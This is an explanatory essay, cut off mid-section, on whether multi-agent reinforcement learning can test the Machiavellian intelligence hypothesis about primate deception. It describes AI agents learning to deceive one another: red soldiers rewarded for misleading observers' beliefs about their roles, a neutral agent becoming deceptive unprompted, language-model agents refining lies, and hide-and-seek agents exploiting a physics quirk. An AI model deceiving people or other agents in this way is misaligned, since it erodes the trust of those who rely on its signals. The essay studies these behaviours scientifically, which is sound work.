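# Differences between multi-agent training and primate social evolution, and what they do to deception

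## How could training artificial agents together test a theory about primate minds?

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, competing and cooperating within social groups was a main driver of primate intelligence. A monkey spends years among the same companions. To do well, it has to know who outranks whom, who will help whom, and when it can get away with cheating. On this view, the individuals who handled these problems best left the most offspring, so primates became more intelligent over generations. Deception is prominent in the argument because fooling a companion seems to take a lot of social knowledge.

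In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers put several computer programs, called agents, into one simulated environment and adjust each by trial and error so that it collects more reward. When the agents are rivals and one gets better, the task gets harder for the others, so their skills can keep improving without a human teacher. This looks a lot like life in a troop of monkeys, which suggests using agents to study how rivals affect the development of a mind. Biologists cannot keep a lineage of baboons free of rivals for a million years to see how its brain evolves, but researchers can train some agents with rivals and some without, and compare them within days.

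Multi-agent training only partly resembles primate social evolution. Artificial agents often share a single neural network. They have no relatives, they forget each game when it ends, and they pursue a reward that a designer specified. Any of these differences could make deception more or less likely, and until someone works out which ones do, it is hard to treat a result from artificial agents as evidence about monkeys.

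### Where the hypothesis came from

Before the 1980s most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with the physical world: finding food, remembering safe places, making tools. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, Richard Byrne looks back after thirty years on the hypothesis he helped to name, and traces the contrary view to a few scattered papers. Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested in 1953, after seeing how male baboons manoeuvred around one another, that social challenges might select for intelligence. Alison Jolly studied lemurs that were highly social but seemed technically inept, and in 1966 she proposed that complex social life might come first and intelligence follow from it. Nicholas Humphrey, a psychologist, knew that captive monkeys handled experimenters' gadgets well, but he could see nothing nearly as hard in their natural surroundings except other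 monkeys. In 1976 he argued that general intelligence was an adaptation to living in groups. Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted these papers alongside newer studies in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*.

The name "Machiavellian intelligence" has caused some confusion, because the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation after fights and alliances as much as trickery. Machiavelli himself advised his prince to be kind and generous as long as it served his interests. *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) calls it a common misconception that the hypothesis concerns only competition. The paper also points out that the label covers several proposals: social life might have given primates some mental adaptations for getting along in groups, sharpened their social understanding in particular, or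 raised their general intelligence. Hopper and colleagues found remarkably little work that formally tests any of these, considering how often people cite the idea.

### What counts as deception

Byrne and Whiten defined tactical deception as the use of a normal behaviour in a context where another individual is likely to misread it, to the deceiver's advantage. The standard example comes from their field records. A young monkey watches an adult monopolize a good patch of food, then screams. His mother, who outranks the adult, rushes to his aid and drives the adult off, leaving him with the food. Screaming is normal for a young monkey, but this scream is deceptive because nobody was hurting him.

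The definition does not require intention. McNally and Jackson (2013) note in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* that an animal can deceive without holding any beliefs about the effects of its actions. Byrne thinks that learning from natural coincidences can explain most of the recorded cases: the monkey once screamed for some other reason, food followed, and he did it again. This requires knowing a lot about companions and learning from very few trials, but not a theory of what the mother is thinking. We can therefore ask whether a neural network deceives without first deciding whether it intends to.

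The definition requires the behaviour to have a normal use that others have come to interpret consistently, and artificial agents' behaviour may lack one. The mother would not have moved if screams had never meant danger.

### The evidence from living primates

The hypothesis claims that social competition produces both deception and intelligence. An experiment has to test these claims separately, because either could be true without the other. Animals might learn a few useful deceptive tricks without becoming more intelligent in general, or keeping track of friends and enemies might make them more intelligent while deception stayed rare.

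The main evidence on deception is a catalogue of incidents that Byrne and Whiten gathered by surveying researchers who studied monkeys and apes. The observers themselves judged which incidents fit the definition. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), an early comparison based on that catalogue, allowed for how heavily researchers had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees had disproportionately many records, and the strepsirhines, the branch of primates that includes the lemurs, had none.

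Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, then compared the deception records with brain measurements. According to *Machiavellian Monkeys*, a science writer's report on the work (Zimmer, 2004), they compared 18 species from all the major branches of the primates. The volume of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, predicted how often a species deceived, even after they adjusted for how much each species had been studied. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect.

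Supporters often cite Byrne and Corp's result, which links larger brains to more deception, as the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it is only indirect evidence that social life caused either one. The analysis measures social life by group size, which did not predict deception. The records of deception are also weak. McNally and Jackson, who used the same catalogue with later additions, warn that it consists almost entirely of anecdotes and may be biased, consciously or unconsciously. An observer who expects chimpanzees to be cunning will probably notice more cunning. In their own analysis of 24 species, neocortex size had no significant effect once they included a score for how many kinds of cooperation a species practises (p = 0.20 for free-ranging animals and 0.93 with captive ones added; the usual threshold is 0.05). With so few species, the analysis could easily miss a modest effect,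 so it weakens Byrne and Corp's result without overturning it.

The claim about intelligence is even harder to test, because no one has a reliable measure of intelligence that works across species. Researchers have mostly used brain size, usually relative to body size. Byrne objects that this ratio measures how much of a burden the brain is to the animal. If one species is much larger than another, the two can have the same ratio but very different numbers of neurons.

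From the early 1990s, Robin Dunbar and others reported that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, challenged the social explanation with a sample of more than 140 species, over three times as many as in earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). After controlling for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and that group size, social system and mating system did not predict brain size. DeCasien's informal account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, traces the project to a conflict between earlier findings. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous species and another in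 species where several males and several females mate with one another, and each had presented its result as support for the social hypothesis. If both results count as support, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

Newer work again supports a role for sociality, but it hasn't settled the matter. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, analysed 128 species with a model that lets brain size lag behind a change in a species' way of life. Shifts to more complex social systems were associated with larger brains, and shifts to a diet of leaves with smaller ones. Group size, the measure the early case relied on, had a small effect contrary to that case. Doubling it was associated with a 2.7% smaller brain over the 73 million years of the primate tree. Grabowski and colleagues trace that effect to the lemurs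 and their relatives, and found no such pattern in the other branches.

Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy*, object to treating diet and group living as rival explanations for large brains. Diet may provide the energy for a large brain and group living the reason to have one, in which case it is a mistake to ask which matters more. They ask, "how big a brain do you really need to eat a fruit?" Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, reports a pattern that fits this view. Brains grew in species that relied on large groups for defence against predators, but grew significantly only where the species also turned to a diet with more fruit. Dunbar has defended the social explanation for more than thirty years, so it would be good for a researcher who favours the dietary explanation to replicate the result.

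Byrne himself no longer thinks the hypothesis can explain all the variation in animal intelligence. The great apes are his main difficulty. They show signs of representing what others know, which most monkeys do not, yet many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape. Apes are distinguished by their technical skill in getting and preparing food. A narrower version of the hypothesis, in which social life improves only social skills, may do better. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 animals from six species and found that group size predicted performance on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. Six species is a small sample, but the result fits the narrower version.

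All of this evidence comes from comparing existing species, using crude proxies for both the cause and the effect. An experiment that varied the amount of rivalry and measured the results would be very valuable, and artificial agents offer a way to run one.

### Hide-and-seek

A well-known OpenAI experiment has nearly everything such a test would need. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world of walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

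The *reward* is the number that training pushes an agent to increase. On each step of the game, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the reverse. This is a *team reward*, which every member receives equally, whoever earned it. An agent that went too far outside the 18-by-18-metre play area lost 10. The reward did not depend directly on how agents used boxes or ramps.

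An *episode* is one game from start to finish, after which the environment resets. Here it lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. A hider whose team stayed hidden for the remaining 144 steps finished with 144 points.

An agent's *policy*, in this case a neural network, is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Each agent observed the positions and speeds of whatever was in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone in front of it, along with readings from 30 distance sensors and which team each agent belonged to. Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. After each large batch of play, the algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected a little more likely and the others a little less likely.

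A second network, the *critic*, provides the expectation in "better than expected" by estimating how much reward will follow from a given situation. In hide-and-seek, the critic received the full state of the environment, including what walls hid from the agent it was helping to train. Researchers use the critic only in training. When the agents play, each has only its own observations and its memory of the game so far.

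In *self-play*, an agent's opponents are current or earlier versions of itself, so they are always about as good as it is. Baker and colleagues went further by using one network for all hiders and seekers. Separate networks went through the same stages but needed more training.

Six strategies appeared in succession. At first seekers chased and hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together into shelters and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to bring a ramp to the shelter wall and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and lock them there. The researchers expected the contest to end at this point, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "surfing" works because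 the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

Rivalry clearly drove these agents to behaviour that no one had asked for. But we can learn rather little from it about deception in the Machiavellian hypothesis, because none of the six strategies is deceptive in Byrne and Whiten's sense. A hider behind a wall keeps the seeker from seeing it, but gives the seeker no signal to misinterpret. By contrast, *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee who had a rival coming up noisily behind him and worked the fear grin off his face before he turned round. The rival saw a calm face, which normally means that an animal is not afraid.

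The experiment offers a little evidence about intelligence. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents separate tests, including navigation, construction and remembering objects that had gone out of view. On several of these, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or performed better in the end than agents trained from scratch, though the differences were not drastic. Much of the hide-and-seek agents' skill seems to have been specific to the game.

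One explanation is that hide-and-seek contains rivals but no social life. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, connects Machiavellian selection to multi-agent training and argues that arms races alone stall. When one side's gain is the other's loss, improving players end up cycling through a small set of strategies that beat each other in turn, and nothing new appears. Lasting relationships allow new strategies to keep developing for longer. Individuals who meet again can trade favours, which makes it worth cheating, then detecting cheats, then evading detection. The argument draws on biology and game theory, and the paper does not run the experiment. If the argument is right, hide-and-seek leaves out the part of primate life that the hypothesis is about.

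### Inflating and suppressing deception

Hide-and-seek departs from primate conditions in at least six ways, and most multi-agent training shares several of them.

| | Agents in hide-and-seek | Monkeys in a troop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What success means | A reward the designers chose, equal across the team | Surviving and leaving offspring |
| Relatives | None | Mothers, siblings and other kin nearby |
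| Brains | One network plays every agent | Each animal has its own |
| Information while learning | The critic receives the whole environment | Each animal has only its own senses |
| Memory of companions | Ends with the game, after 240 steps | Lasts for years |
| Mental capacity | Fixed at 1.6 million adjustable numbers | Changes over generations, at a cost in energy |

A seventh difference does not show up here because these agents began with no knowledge. Many newer agents start out as language models, which have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal about lying.

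Here, a difference *inflates* deception if it makes deception appear more often than it would under primate conditions, all else equal, and *suppresses* deception if it makes it appear less often. Nobody can train agents under fully primate conditions, so the comparison is partly hypothetical. The closest available comparison is between two training runs that differ in only one feature, and for several of the seven differences, no one has published such a pair.

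The value of a result as evidence depends on whether the training set-up inflates or suppresses deception. If agents learn to deceive one another in a set-up that inflates deception, this is weak support for the claim that rivalry made primates deceptive, because the set-up may have caused the deception. If they deceive one another in a set-up that suppresses it, the support is much stronger. If no deception appears, this counts against the claim only if the conditions favoured deception. Even the best result would show only that rivalry is enough to produce deception, not that it did so in the ancestors of baboons.

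A difference between multi-agent training and primate evolution may also change the kind of deception without changing the amount. The young monkey's scream works because his mother will come running and outranks the adult at the food. Agents without relatives couldn't use that trick, but they might learn another, such as dragging a ramp towards an empty corner so that the seekers search there. If the two tricks were equally common, a count of deceptive acts would show no difference between the monkeys and the agents.

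## How much of the deception comes from the reward the designers chose?

The young monkey whose scream wins him food becomes more likely to scream again, because food is rewarding. The food also improves his *fitness*, roughly the number of offspring he goes on to leave, but he doesn't learn from that, because the offspring arrive years after the scream. An animal can't learn from its own death either. Over many generations, selection shaped what monkeys find rewarding, because those that found the right things rewarding left more descendants. A monkey can therefore like fruit and fear leopards without knowing anything about fitness.

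Agents in multi-agent training also learn from reward, but in most cases a designer specifies that reward, often in a line or two, and selection plays no part in shaping it. If the agents deceive one another, the cause might be rivalry, as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis predicts, or it might be the reward the designer chose.

### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish precisely between reward and fitness. They consider a learner that might be born into any of a range of environments, and a fitness function that assigns a score to each whole life. They score each reward function by the average fitness of a learner that lives with it in many of these environments. The *optimal reward function* is the one with the highest average. The learner pursues reward during its life, and fitness matters only for comparing reward functions.

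Researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on an agent that lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Every step on which the agent was not hungry added one to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The obvious reward function, which rewards the agent only for not being hungry, did very poorly. Under the best one, a hungry agent lost 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and only 0.01 if it was not. The agent did best with a penalty for thirst, although thirst appears nowhere in the fitness function. The penalty also had to be the right size, because some reward functions kept the agent from thirst much more effectively but left it with lower fitness.

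So a reward can promote fitness without resembling it, and rewarding agents directly for success does not put them in a monkey's position. Fitness also reflects every consequence of an act. A monkey who cheats may be beaten or lose an ally, which lowers his fitness whether or not anyone foresaw it. An agent's reward reflects such harm only if the harm eventually affects something the designer included in the reward.

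A designer's reward can affect deception in three ways. The rules of the game may make concealment necessary to win, a bonus may reward agents for misleading others, or extra terms in the reward may favour openness.

### Games that force players to hide

In a *hidden-role game*, players belong to secret teams. In the party game Mafia, for example, a few mafiosi who know one another eliminate a villager each night, and by day all the players vote to eliminate a suspect. A mafioso whose behaviour gives him away is soon voted out. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses such games mathematically. In one version, the uninformed majority can send messages to a trusted mediator. Infiltrators can send false messages too, but to avoid exposure and stay in the game, they must send only messages that some honest player could have sent.

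Their analysis also depends on the assumption that the majority settles on a strategy first and that the infiltrators know it. If the order were reversed, the majority could agree on a passphrase that the infiltrators had never heard and expose them in the first round. A deceiver has to know how the others normally behave in order to pass as one of them. A monkey learns this by living among his companions for years, whereas the analysis assumes that the infiltrators already know it.

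We can tell little about whether rivalry produces deception from agents that learn to conceal themselves in a game like Mafia, because the designers chose a game that the minority side can't win honestly. That choice clearly inflates the amount of deception. Monkeys in a troop also compete, but most of them don't have to pretend to be someone else to avoid expulsion.

Deception needs rewards that conflict on some occasions but agree often enough for receivers to keep heeding signals, or else receivers who keep listening anyway. When agents can talk, their messages usually carry no penalty, commit them to nothing and cannot be checked. According to the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a sender whose interests diverge from the receiver's may then send whatever serves itself, and the receiver has less reason to pay attention. If receivers stop listening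 altogether, senders have no signal left to misuse, so rewards that set agents more against one another do not always produce more deception. Receivers seem to keep listening in *Evolving Deception* (2026), where language-model agents won more often as they refined their lies.

### Rescue the General

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a hidden-role game with a reward for deception that they could switch on and off. In its main scenario, six soldiers move around a map. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes two of them working together. One red soldier doesn't know where the general is and must find and shoot him. The sixth, a green lumberjack, harvests trees and has no stake in what happens to the general.

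Red soldiers can see which team a nearby soldier belongs to, but blue and green soldiers cannot, and blue soldiers do not even know who their own teammates are. The soldiers can only move and shoot, not talk. Each wears a distinctive colour, so others can remember what it did earlier. Every soldier sees only a few tiles in each direction.

| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General killed | +10 | 0 | −10 |
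| General rescued | −10 | 0 | Brings the team's total to 10 |
| Time runs out | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Blue also gets small rewards for reaching the general and moving him towards the edge. No reward in the table is for deception. Deception could still help red, because a red soldier that blue mistakes for a lumberjack may live long enough to find the general. Aitchison and colleagues designed the game so that playing well would require this kind of extended deception.

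For half of their training runs they added a bonus. It depends on ρ (the Greek letter rho), the factor by which an action raises an observer's belief in the agent's true role:

ρ = π\*(a) / [π_red(a) P(red) + π_green(a) P(green) + π_blue(a) P(blue)]

Here π_red(a) is the probability that a red soldier in this situation would take action *a*, and likewise for the other colours, while π\*(a) is the same probability for the agent's true role. P(red) is the probability that the observer gave to the agent being red before it acted. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief in the true role after the action is ρ times what it was before. The bonus, −log ρ, is negative when the action strengthens that belief (ρ above 1) and positive when it shifts belief towards a wrong role (ρ below 1).

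Suppose a blue soldier is watching the red one and knows only how many soldiers of each color there are. Three of the other five are blue, one is red and one is green, so it starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 that the soldier it is watching is blue, red or green. The action probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| What the red soldier does | If red | If green | If blue | ρ | Belief that it is red, afterwards | Bonus |
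| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoots towards the general | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.33 | 0.67 | −1.20 |
| Walks up to a tree | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 | +1.16 |
| Wanders about | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 | +0.27 |

For the revealing act, the denominator is 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.12. So ρ is 0.40 / 0.12 = 3.33, the observer's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.67, and the bonus is −log 3.33 = −1.20 (using natural logarithms). For the misleading act, the denominator is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.16. So ρ is 0.31, the observer's belief falls to about 0.06, and the bonus is +1.16.

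A red soldier that behaves exactly as the table describes receives an average bonus of about −0.28 (0.40 × (−1.20) + 0.05 × 1.16 + 0.55 × 0.27). In general, if observers know exactly how each role acts in the agent's actual situation, no way of acting earns a positive bonus on average. The best the agent can do is zero, by behaving so much like everyone else that its actions carry no information about its role. To earn more, red has to visit trees more often than blue expects, or take advantage of something blue doesn't know. For example, Aitchison and colleagues describe red shooting at the general while a blue soldier looks on. If blue is unaware that the general is there, the shot may not reveal red's role.

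The bonus therefore rewards something slightly broader than tactical deception, because red receives it even when misleading others brings no advantage in the game.

Red cannot directly observe what blue expects, so an additional network learns to predict what the other soldiers predict about red. The researchers used this network only in training. They scaled the bonus to provide about a quarter of red's reward so that it would not distract red from winning.

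### What the bonus did

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. By the end, blue soldiers trained against reds with the bonus gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 (95% confidence interval ± 0.08), compared with 0.707 (± 0.07) for blue soldiers trained against ordinary reds. The intervals overlap, and the difference is roughly 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. The bonus probably made red harder to identify, but four runs on each side are too few to be sure.

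They also calculated that a blue soldier relying on head counts alone would score 0.659, and concluded that deceptive reds left blue worse off than if it had no observations. The data don't establish this, because 0.659 lies inside both intervals. The benchmark is also hard to reproduce. Their averages are geometric, but a blue soldier that is certain of its own role and uses the 0.6 and 0.2 above for the other five players gets a geometric average of about 0.45 when all six are alive, so they must have averaged in some other way. Comparing the two groups therefore gives better evidence than comparing either with the head count.

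The bonus raised red's average score only slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10. If every game had ended in a rescue or a killing, red would have won about 6% of games without the bonus and 14% with it. The difference is statistically significant but appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents and then did as well as before.

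Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though the game's designers meant deception to be necessary. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been worth less to red than they expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy may have been difficult to learn.

The higher score favours the second explanation. Reds rewarded for misleading found a way of playing that won more often, and reds rewarded only for winning never found it. This may be because the bonus rewards each step of the disguise, while the reward for winning arrives only when the game ends. Without the bonus, a soldier that acts like a lumberjack for a while and then gives itself away gains nothing from the first part, so training has little to reinforce.

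Still, the gain was only 1.5 points out of a possible 20, so deception can't have helped much, at least in the form these agents learned. The bonus might also have helped for reasons unrelated to deception. A reward at every step can guide learning better than one at the end, and red may have picked up useful habits, such as staying near other soldiers, while earning it. It would help a lot to remove the bonus from reds that have learned to deceive and keep training them. If they went on deceiving, that would mean deception is useful but hard to discover, whereas if they gradually stopped, it never helped enough to be worth doing. Aitchison and colleagues don't report such a run, but they do ask whether a larger bonus would raise the score further or distract red from winning.

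Blue learned to act honestly against both kinds of red, as expected of soldiers that need to find one another. The neutral green soldier began honestly but became more and more deceptive, although nobody had planned this and green never received a bonus. The researchers recorded the bonus that every soldier would have earned, including those that did not receive it. They suspect that once red had learned to pass for green, blue became hostile to anything that looked green, so green had to look like something else to survive.

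Green is the agent in this experiment most like a monkey. It is rewarded for collecting wood, much as the young monkey is rewarded with food, and it deceived because this helped it stay alive to collect more. But if the researchers' suspicion is right, green's deception depended on red pretending to be green, which red did only when it received a bonus. The bonus may therefore have produced green's deception indirectly. The runs in which no agent received a bonus are the ones to check for evidence that an ordinary reward is enough to produce deception.

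### Rewards that favour openness

Designers can also push in the other direction. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), an agent called Alice knows which goal gives a reward in the current episode, and a second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains on her own reward plus β × *I*, where *I* is the *mutual information* between her goal and her actions, a measure of how much her actions reveal about her goal. Suppose one goal is to the left and the other to the right. Bob can identify Alice's goal from her first step if she turns towards it at once, but he learns nothing from that step if she walks straight ahead whichever goal she has. With a positive β she learns to reveal her goal, and with a negative β she learns to hide it. In two simple games, Bob earned more reward after watching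 an Alice trained to reveal her goal and less after watching one trained to hide it.

Hiding in this sense stops short of deception, because when *I* is zero, Bob can only guess and is wrong no more often than chance. A bonus of −log ρ also rewards leaving an observer more confident in something false. Alice trains alone and never meets Bob, so whether she hides depends on the sign the designer chooses for β, not on rivalry.

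A more common approach is to give agents *social preferences*, terms in the reward that depend on how others are doing. The simplest adds α times the other agents' average reward to an agent's own. Suppose a trick raises an agent's own reward by 5 and lowers the reward of one of its four companions by 8. The companions' average falls by 2, so the trick changes the agent's total reward by 5 − 2α, which is a loss once α exceeds 2.5. Such a term should suppress deception that harms others.

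*Inequity aversion*, another social preference, could discourage or encourage deception. An agent loses reward for being ahead of the others, with weight β, and for being behind them, with weight α. (This β is unrelated to Alice's.) The penalty for being ahead reduces what a leading agent can gain by a trick. But an agent that is behind gains from anything that lowers the leader's reward, even if it gets nothing else from it, so the penalty for being behind could make deception more attractive. These effects follow from the formulas, but the experiments with social preferences discussed here measured cooperation, not deception.

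Most work on social preferences gives each agent the others' rewards, which no animal could observe. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that information. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what the others observe and do, estimating what it would have earned in their place. In two of three games, agents using these estimates did as well as agents that saw the true rewards, and in the third they produced less in total. This is closer to how a monkey might judge how a companion is doing, but each agent still receives the others' complete observations and actions during training, so none of them could feign hunger as a monkey might.

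Some designers go further and let agents add to one another's reward, usually to encourage cooperation. Chelărescu (2021) reviews these methods in *Deception in Social Learning* and warns that they mostly assume agents with similar policies. An agent competing with the rest could use the rewards it gives to train them into habits that serve it and harm them, without their noticing. A monkey can offer a companion food or grooming, but the companion's own evolved tastes determine how rewarding the gift is. Direct access to another's reward has no counterpart in a troop, and it probably increases the opportunities for deception. Chelărescu does not test his warning by experiment.

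### Letting the rewards evolve

If the problem is that designers choose the reward, researchers could let selection shape it instead, as it did for monkeys. They have been trying this since at least 1991, when Ackley and Littman bred agents that inherited their rewards with mutations, according to the related-work survey in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021). That paper also evolves rewards, for playing the video game Pong with an opponent.

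In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved part of the agents' reward in games where everyone does badly if all the players act selfishly. In Cleanup, five players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only if the players leave enough of them on the trees. Each agent received the game's reward plus an extra amount from a small *reward network*, which took as input how well each of the five players had been doing. The agents learned their behavior in the ordinary way, while the reward networks evolved by mutation and selection in a population of 50.

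The rewards that evolved depended on how selection worked. When each agent had its own reward network, selection acted on individual scores, and players met at random, the extra rewards were selfish. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without reward networks, which ended up collecting nothing. When the five players in a game shared one reward network and selection acted on their total score (a counterpart of group selection), they learned to cooperate and did as well as agents with a hand-written aversion to inequity. In Cleanup, the evolved network in effect made other players' success rewarding in itself. The rewards that evolved in Harvest were more complicated, perhaps because players there need to keep one another from taking too much.

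Separate reward networks worked too, but only when the program matched cooperators with cooperators. It ranked players in Cleanup by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last game, so no agent could raise its rank by only appearing to clean. In a primate troop, a cheat who passes for a helper gets the benefits of helpers' company, which is one of the main benefits deception could bring. Wang and colleagues also let every agent know the others' rewards perfectly, and they name noisier signals and "even deception" as natural next steps. So the experiment lets selection choose what agents want but gives them almost no way to deceive one another. It can show that selection sometimes produces rewards that would make harming others unattractive, but not whether selection would also produce a desire to mislead them.

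Selection in that experiment still used a score the researchers had defined. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) uses no such score. Its agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Low energy makes death more likely, and high energy makes reproduction more likely. A child inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations. Starting from random rewards, the agents evolved rewards for eating. Their rewards for movement became either slightly negative or strongly positive. The positive ones were surprising because they make agents waste energy.

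A follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), let prey and predators evolve their rewards together for about 500 generations of prey. Newborns inherited what they found rewarding but, unlike Wang's agents, had to learn how to behave from scratch. In most runs, prey came to find the sight of a predator unpleasant. In two of the five runs under standard conditions, however, most prey found it pleasant, and these prey also strongly liked the sight of one another. In another run, two families of prey coexisted, one that stayed in groups and one that kept apart and turned away sharply from predators. A designer writing a reward for prey would surely have made predators unpleasant. So for deception too, we can't be very confident that rewards written by hand would match those social life would select for.

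A compromise is to write fitness itself into the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a reward that gives an agent +1 for every newborn and −1 for every death, weighted by how many genes the agent shares with that individual. Designers then don't have to guess at particular tastes, but the reward may not reproduce a monkey's situation. Singh and colleagues found that their hungry and thirsty agent did worse with rewards tied to fitness alone than with rewards that also penalized thirst. An agent rewarded directly for births might likewise be slow to learn the small social skills that lead to them, which could include deception.

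None of the experiments with evolving rewards gave agents much to gain by misleading one another. Rescue the General did, but its rewards were fixed in advance. Combining evolving rewards with this game would be fairly simple. The deception bonus already has an adjustable weight, which Aitchison and colleagues set to 0.5 for red in half of their runs and to 0 for everyone else. Researchers could instead let each soldier inherit its own weight with small mutations, and let soldiers with higher game scores leave more copies. The rise from −8.71 to −7.21 suggests that red's weight would move above zero, for the same reason that a dislike of thirst helped an agent whose fitness counted only food. If it did, selection would have produced a taste for deceiving others in a game whose score doesn't reward deception, and nobody could attribute that taste to a bonus the designers had decided to give.

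## Does having no relatives make artificial agents more deceptive?

The soldiers in Rescue the General have teammates but no relatives. A monkey's companions may include her mother, sisters and offspring, who share many of her genes. If she tricks one of them out of food, some of the harm falls on copies of her own genes, so selection can favor honesty with relatives. Most artificial agents face no such pressure, which suggests that they should deceive one another more than monkeys do.

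The best evidence that having no relatives makes artificial agents more deceptive comes from simulated robots. They evolved misleading signals when they lived among unrelated robots and honest signals when they lived among clones. But monkeys live in groups that include both relatives and non-relatives, and having families also gives them occasions for deception that agents lack.

### Hamilton's rule

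In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping another individual at one's own expense. The behaviour spreads when

rb − c > 0

Here *c* is what the helper loses by helping, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their *relatedness*, meaning their genetic similarity above the population average. Relatedness is 0 for two random members of the population, one eighth for cousins, one half for full siblings and 1 for clones. Only similarity above the average counts, because a gene that makes its carriers help everyone equally also helps the carriers of rival genes, so it doesn't become more common.

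Suppose a monkey finds a fruit tree and calls out. She loses 2 units of food by sharing, and the monkey who hears her gains 6. If the listener is her full sister, Hamilton's rule gives 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, so selection favours calling. If the listener is a cousin, it gives 0.125 × 6 − 2 = −1.25, so selection favours keeping quiet.

By the same reasoning, a deception in which the deceiver gains *g* and the victim loses *d* spreads when g − rd > 0, where *r* is the relatedness between them. If a false alarm wins the caller 3 units of fruit and the victim loses 4, false alarms spread when *r* is below 3/4.

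| Victim | Relatedness | Net effect (3 − 4r) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger | 0 | +3 |
| Half-sister | 0.25 | +2 |
| Full sister | 0.5 | +1 |
| Clone | 1 | −1 |

The trick's net benefit to the deceiver falls as relatedness rises, but it remains positive for all four victims except the clone. If the victim lost 10, tricking a full sister would have no net benefit either. So relatedness weakens the incentive to deceive but doesn't always remove it, and the effect is greatest where deception does a lot of harm for a small gain.

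### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall. A neural network steered each robot and decided whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven, who split it equally. By changing the value of kept and shared items, the researchers could set *c* and *b* exactly, which nobody can do with wild animals.

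Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by cloning. For example, in a group of seven robots with the same genome and one unrelated robot, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pick a robot and then one of its companions. In 42 of them the two are clones, so relatedness is about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each combination.

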